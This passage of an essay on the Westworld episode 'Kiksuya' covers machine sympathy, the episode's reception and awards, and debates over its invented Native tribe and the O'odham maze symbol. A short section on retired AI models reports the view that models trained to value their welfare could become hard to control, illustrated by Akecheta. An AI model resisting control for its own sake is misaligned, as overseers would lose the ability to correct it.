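Whether any of this matters morally depends on whether hosts can be wronged. In *It's Westworld. What's Wrong With Cruelty to Robots?*, Bloom and Harris suggest that watching the series can convince viewers in a way a seminar can't. You can still raise the question intellectually, they write, but "in your heart and your gut, you already know the answer." /Film's reviewer reacted similarly to the cold storage scene, saying that no earlier episode had made him feel such empathy for the hosts.

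That is a problem for the argument. The hosts had been dying on screen for a season and a half, and the eighth episode changed the writing and acting but nothing about the hosts' minds. Krug, who studies how the series uses sentimental conventions, gives an example of misplaced sympathy. In the first season, William has to watch as Dolores is cut open to show her machinery, and Krug argues that the scene invites viewers to pity him for his hopeless love. When Dolores explains why she wants to keep her grief, Bernard asks whether the staff wrote that for her. "In part," she says, because she had adapted some dialogue about love. People borrow words for their grief too, so this doesn't show that she feels nothing, but it does show that a moving speech proves little about what the speaker feels.

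*The philosophy of Westworld* raises the possibility that the androids are philosophical zombies, beings that behave as we do but experience nothing. A zombie Akecheta would tell the same story in the same voice, and we would cry just as much, because we would be watching the same performance by a human actor, McClarnon.

Indifference to a machine is no better than sympathy as evidence of what it is like inside. Ford had Akecheta rewritten so that guests wouldn't pity him, and it worked. A designer who can reduce sympathy this way can presumably increase it too. Sympathy is a good reason to investigate what a machine is like inside, but it is a poor substitute for that investigation.

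### Retired models

A retired AI model is roughly comparable to Kohana in cold storage, because its stored weights are inactive but could be run again. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed on its website to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had.

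Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was also banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban covers only extreme cases, and the company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs aren't conscious and don't suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Akecheta illustrates this worry fairly well, since he becomes a serious problem for Delos once he decides that what happens to hosts matters.

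## Why was the episode acclaimed, and what did critics dispute?

About 1.44 million people watched "Kiksuya" when HBO first broadcast it on 10 June 2018, more than had watched the previous week's episode. The reviews are better evidence of its quality than the audience size, since viewers tuned in before they had seen it. Rotten Tomatoes collected 38 reviews, of which 95% were favourable, with an average score of 9.34 out of 10. Its summary credits McClarnon with lifting the episode above the series' "frequent philosophical filler".

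### What reviewers liked

Many reviewers were relieved to get a story told in order after the season had spent seven weeks jumping between timelines. "Kiksuya" follows one man's life from start to finish. Handlen, who gave it an A-minus in The A.V. Club, was pleased that it "builds to an actual conclusion" and that the script didn't hide what it was doing. Nick Joy of Sci-Fi Bulletin gave it ten out of ten and thought the episode revealed more secrets than viewers would expect.

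Akecheta's goals are also clear. According to The Ringer, he wants to find his wife because he loves her, wake the other hosts because they deserve to know what is happening to them, and escape because hosts don't belong in a prison. By contrast, Nerdist's *WESTWORLD’s Best Episode Looks Nothing Like Its Other Episodes* complains that viewers don't know Dolores's goal or methods that season, so they can't tell whether she is making progress or care much if she isn't.

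Nearly everyone praised McClarnon. Rolling Stone called the episode the series' best hour "by a considerable margin". Its reviewer had admired him as a nearly silent killer in the second season of *Fargo* and thought *Westworld* had been wasting him. Until then he had mostly just looked menacing under paint. Here he plays a husband, an outcast, a murderer and a prophet, all recognisably the same man. The reviewer singled out the scene in which Ford questions Akecheta and McClarnon grinds out each word as if against his will. Nerdist gave Julia Jones equal credit for the love story.

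Briesewitz's contribution as director is harder to judge. Paste's reviewer, who gave the episode 8.8, joked that it was unfair to the season's other directors that she got such a focused script. Reviewers disagreed about the music. For the cold storage scene, the composer Ramin Djawadi used a piano version of Nirvana's "Heart-Shaped Box". /Film's reviewer slightly preferred it to the orchestral version in the season's trailer, while Rolling Stone's was tired of the show's rock covers. Paste's reviewer had been thinking about Buddhism and rebirth when the song began, and took the choice of Nirvana as a pun.

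### What they didn't like

The Ringer praised the episode but criticized the rest of the season. Its critic was struck by how well the series could work when it was clear and brief, and by how rarely it tried to be. In both of the season's main timelines, characters were chasing the same host's control unit for data that nobody had explained. Even Maeve's love for her daughter was turning into a telepathic power that someone else had presumably given her. HBO was an early investor in The Ringer, so the site had no obvious reason to be harsh.

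Other admirers said much the same. Some of the acclaim probably came from the episode telling a love story in order, in a series that usually told its stories out of order, but that doesn't explain the praise for McClarnon.

The change of focus also left /Film's reviewer feeling a disconnect, because the series had worked so long to make viewers care about its main characters and then made them care about someone else. He expected the old plots to return the following week. Handlen could see why some viewers might be frustrated that so little happens in the present, where Hale learns about Maeve's power, Akecheta takes in Maeve's daughter, and Emily collects her father.

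The retconning reminded /Film's reviewer of the later seasons of *Lost*, in which he thought the writers were inventing answers at random. He asked whether the revelation about why Akecheta had visited Maeve's home worked or was a cop-out, and answered, "Let's say both." Nerdist's reviewer thought the old details fit together beautifully.

The revelation doesn't have to contradict the earlier scenes, since Maeve was frightened and could have been wrong about why he was there. The Ringer notes that the episode explains why Ghost Nation hadn't been killing humans since the revolt, a puzzle from earlier in the season. That suggests the writers had prepared for the revelation within the second season, though not necessarily in the first.

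### Awards and later standing

The Television Academy gave *Westworld* 21 Emmy nominations in 2018, but none were for "Kiksuya" or McClarnon. Eight went to "Akane No Mai", the episode set in a Japanese-themed park, which won for its hairstyling and make-up. Jimmi Simpson, who plays the young William, got a guest-actor nomination for "Reunion", the episode in which Akecheta appears without his paint. "Kiksuya" aired early enough to qualify, since "The Passenger", which aired two weeks later, was nominated for its visual effects. Winter Is Coming complained on the day of the nominations that voters had snubbed McClarnon.

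Joy predicted in his review that this would be the episode shortlisted for the Hugos, the science-fiction awards that members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote for. It wasn't among the six 2019 finalists for short dramatic works listed by The Hugo Awards. "Janet(s)", an episode of *The Good Place*, won, and Monáe's *Dirty Computer*, which Johnson compares with "Kiksuya", was a finalist. But "Kiksuya" was among the ten nominees just below the finalists, according to Dreaming About Other Worlds' *2019 Hugo Award Longlist* (2020), a blog post drawn from the published voting figures.

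The episode has remained more highly regarded than its awards record would suggest. Winter Is Coming's *Every episode of Westworld season 2 ranked worst to first* (2018) ranks it first and calls it probably the best episode of the first two seasons. In 2020 Bryant wrote that many people regarded it as one of the decade's best episodes of television. In 2021, after the third season, Faucheux named it and "Akane No Mai" among the strongest episodes of the second, and remarked on how much people had already written about "Kiksuya".

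### The invented tribe

Much of the writing on the episode was about whether it exposes a stereotype of Native Americans or keeps using it. Ghost Nation had raided, scalped and killed for a season and a half. Bryant calls the tribe an "intentionally indecipherable pastiche", based partly on Plains peoples with touches of the Southwest.

Defenders usually attribute the pastiche to the park rather than to the show. Ford made up the tribe for paying guests, and "Kiksuya" shows him doing it, then lets one of the tribe's members tell the story. The technicians explain that dehumanising Akecheta will make guests feel better about beating him. McClarnon, who found it freeing to play a member of an invented tribe, told Paste that audiences are smart enough to understand whose idea it was. The Christian magazine Relevant agreed that the episode countered anti-Indigenous tropes, and placed it in a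 small group of westerns sympathetic to Native people, with *Longmire*, *Wind River* and *Hostiles*.

The defence explains why Ford's park would have a tribe of painted raiders, but the show's makers chose to make a series about such a park. A recap on the website of the Pittsburgh television station WPXI said that the earlier episodes felt a little too much as if the writers were having their cake and eating it. Paste's reviewer also wondered whether the setting was just an easy way for television to use extreme stereotypes. He recalled that the season's first episode shows, in close-up, a technician cutting open a dead Ghost Nation warrior's scalp, and thought it did so simply for the image.

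### Brewer and the two roles

Graham Lee Brewer, a member of the Cherokee Nation, praised the episode in High Country News. He argued that the writers first exaggerate the stereotype and keep Ghost Nation nearly invisible, much as Indigenous people are in American life. Then they give one of its members complexity and value, which few Indigenous actors get the chance to portray. The twist that /Film half suspected of being a cop-out matters to Brewer's argument because it makes viewers reconsider a man they had taken for a savage.

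Not every viewer had taken Akecheta for a savage. In The Representation Project's *The Noble "Savages" of Westworld Revealed*, the writer asks whether the audience fell for the same trick as the park's guests, answers "I did not", and doubts that many other fans of colour did either. The episode's lesson about prejudice may be less impressive to viewers who have experienced prejudice themselves.

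Brewer's own reservation is that Akecheta's programming gives him only two options, "the simple plainsman or the vicious warrior". The defence partly answers this, because the company's writers created both roles and the story is about how Akecheta escapes them. He washes off the warrior's paint but doesn't go back to being a contented villager. He becomes an investigator and then a recruiter, which nobody at Delos had planned.

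The Representation Project thinks this only makes Akecheta a "noble savage", a stereotype in which Native people are naturally good because civilisation hasn't spoiled them. The peaceful village fits that stereotype, and a solemn leader guiding his people to a better world is a familiar role for a Native character. But the label overlooks much of what he does in between. He kidnaps his wife, frightens the family he means to help, and mistakes a building site for the door to that world. He gains most of his wisdom by finding things out, and some of what he concludes is wrong.

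Brewer also takes up an objection that Aaron Bady made in *The New Yorker* after the first season. Bady described racism as "the insistence on imagining a code where none exists", but in *Westworld* the code does exist, and Ghost Nation's warriors are violent because someone programmed them to be. The allegory therefore risks granting the racist premise that a people's character is written into them. "Kiksuya" is less vulnerable to this objection than earlier episodes because Akecheta is Native under both of his programs but gentle under one and murderous under the other. The company made him violent to suit what it wanted to sell.

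### Real Lakota in a made-up nation

Lou Cornum, a Navajo writer who studies science fiction, was more critical of the episode. In *What Are We Really Getting Out Of “Westworld”?*, written for BuzzFeed News between the ninth episode and the finale, Cornum calls its story well suited to questions about being human and being programmed. But Cornum doubts that accurate Lakota does much for a tribe that never existed, and asks what sense a language makes without the society that speaks it. The production moved a Plains language to the red deserts of the Southwest and dressed its speakers in a mixture of peoples' clothes. In the story, William correctly tells Akecheta that Lakota is only the language Ford gave him.

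McClarnon's point about the invented tribe is a better defense of the clothes than of the language. Lakota belongs to real people, and careful translation and coaching don't make Ghost Nation one of their communities or teach viewers anything about how Lakota people live.

Still, Cornum thinks the episode probably had more Lakota in it than most people in the United States had ever heard at once. McClarnon, who checked his pronunciation with his mother, told Paste that strangers often tell him his various roles have taught them something, including that "this language was still alive". An hour of Lakota on HBO, with a Lakota actor in the lead, is worth having, although Cornum is right that it doesn't make the tribe on screen any less invented.

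Quartz's *In “Westworld,” technologists appropriate indigenous traditions as their own* complains more broadly about borrowing. It connects Akecheta's past lives with Aboriginal Australian, Mayan and Dharmic beliefs, and the hosts' shared network with Native ideas of interconnection. These resemblances are loose, and a computer network doesn't need a source in folklore. The maze would have been a much better example of borrowing.

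### Where the maze comes from

Cornum points out that the design of Arnold's maze comes from the Tohono O'odham of southern Arizona. *The O'odham Maze of Life and Personhood*, published by the Bowers Museum in California just before the second season, also traces the show's symbol to O'odham tradition. The design is also the official seal of the Salt River Pima-Maricopa Indian Community near Phoenix, whose *The SRPMIC Great Seal* describes it as an ancient pattern of the southern Arizona tribes.

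The figure in the O'odham design is Elder Brother, or I'itoi, and the maze is his house. In the Bowers Museum's version, he makes people out of earth after a flood and treats them badly, so they kill him. He comes back to life after four days, gathers an army and conquers them. In old age he fears another attack and turns his home into a maze where his attackers get lost and suffocate. Details differ between families. According to Pima County Public Library's *Man in the Maze*, I'itoi won the earth in a struggle with Yellow Buzzard and Coyote, then retired to a cave at the top of Baboquivari Peak. Many Tohono O'odham still climb there once a year to leave him a small gift.

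The maze also stands for a person's life. In Dorothy Lewis's telling, which the Salt River community publishes, its turns are the places where something terrible happens, such as the death of a child, and you have to pick yourself up and go on. At the centre you reach your dream, the Sun God blesses you, and you die. The community says he then passes you into the next world.

This story is very close to *Westworld*. A maker mistreats his creatures and they kill him, as Dolores kills Ford. Akecheta loses his wife, keeps going, dies on purpose and eventually reaches another world where she is waiting. Some of these similarities may be coincidental, since plenty of stories have cruel creators and grieving travellers, but the design is not. The museum suggests that the series moved the man from the entrance to the centre to suit its plot.

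Cornum's objection is strongest on the maze, because the episode repeats the appropriation of a sacred symbol without exposing it. In the first season Teddy calls the maze an old native myth, but he doesn't say whose. In "Kiksuya" the symbol reaches Akecheta as the park's own invention, and a Native hero spends years spreading it without anyone mentioning the people it came from. One could extend the usual defence and say that the series is criticising the park's founder for taking the symbol, but viewers would have to know that he took it.

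### Kohana and Wichapi

Cornum also writes that the episode's Native women "mostly wail and make eyes". Wichapi (Irene Bedard) does more than that. She realizes that the man in her home isn't her son, and her talk of "the ones below" gives Akecheta the idea of looking among the dead. Kohana remembers a life that Delos took from her, then leaves everything she knows to look for a door. But Wichapi's most prominent scene shows her collapsing in tears when Akecheta brings back her son's braid, and Kohana spends much of the episode missing or switched off.

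Akecheta's narration makes this worse. Kohana appears as the woman he loved and lost, and viewers never learn what she thought of her second life or of the husband she had in it. Even her best line, "Take my heart when you go," passes to Maeve in the closing scene. Reviewers admired Jones's acting, but that is praise for her performance, not for how the part was written.

Blaming Ford for Kohana's limited role does little to answer the criticism. He and his staff may have written her as a devoted wife, but the series had already given Dolores and Maeve similar roles and let both characters outgrow them. Brewer cites the writer Rebecca Nagle, who observed that no show had ever starred a Native American woman, and notes that Netflix had cast a white woman as a Lakota character in *Unbreakable Kimmy Schmidt*. In 2018, Native actresses had few chances of finding a better part elsewhere.

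### One episode at a time

Cornum objected that, after so much talk of hearts and honour, Dolores and Teddy "unceremoniously" shoot the Ghost Nation warriors in the next episode, and noted that only one of them, Wanahton, speaks or appears in the credits. The scene shows how ruthless Dolores has become, but it does so by killing characters the series had just presented sympathetically, and most of them remain anonymous.

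Cornum expected "Kiksuya" to remain "a curious and tragic detour". The finale partly contradicted this by giving Akecheta's story an ending, but he returned in the fourth season mainly to guide Bernard and never again had a story of his own. The Representation Project had asked why he got only one episode when Dolores and Maeve were central characters, and reviewers who loved the episode also wanted more of him. /Film's reviewer wanted McClarnon in the main cast, and Nerdist's begged the series not to leave Akecheta behind again.

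Brewer thought more episodes focusing on the ensemble cast would give the writers more chances to explore race and identity, and blamed much of Hollywood's bad record on a lack of Indigenous input. McClarnon told Paste that the growing number of Native writers and directors mattered "because we can start telling our own stories". He was already helping his friend, the filmmaker Sterlin Harjo, to get projects seen. Harjo went on to create the comedy *Reservation Dogs* with Taika Waititi. It began in 2021 with a team of Indigenous writers and directors, and McClarnon played the local policeman.
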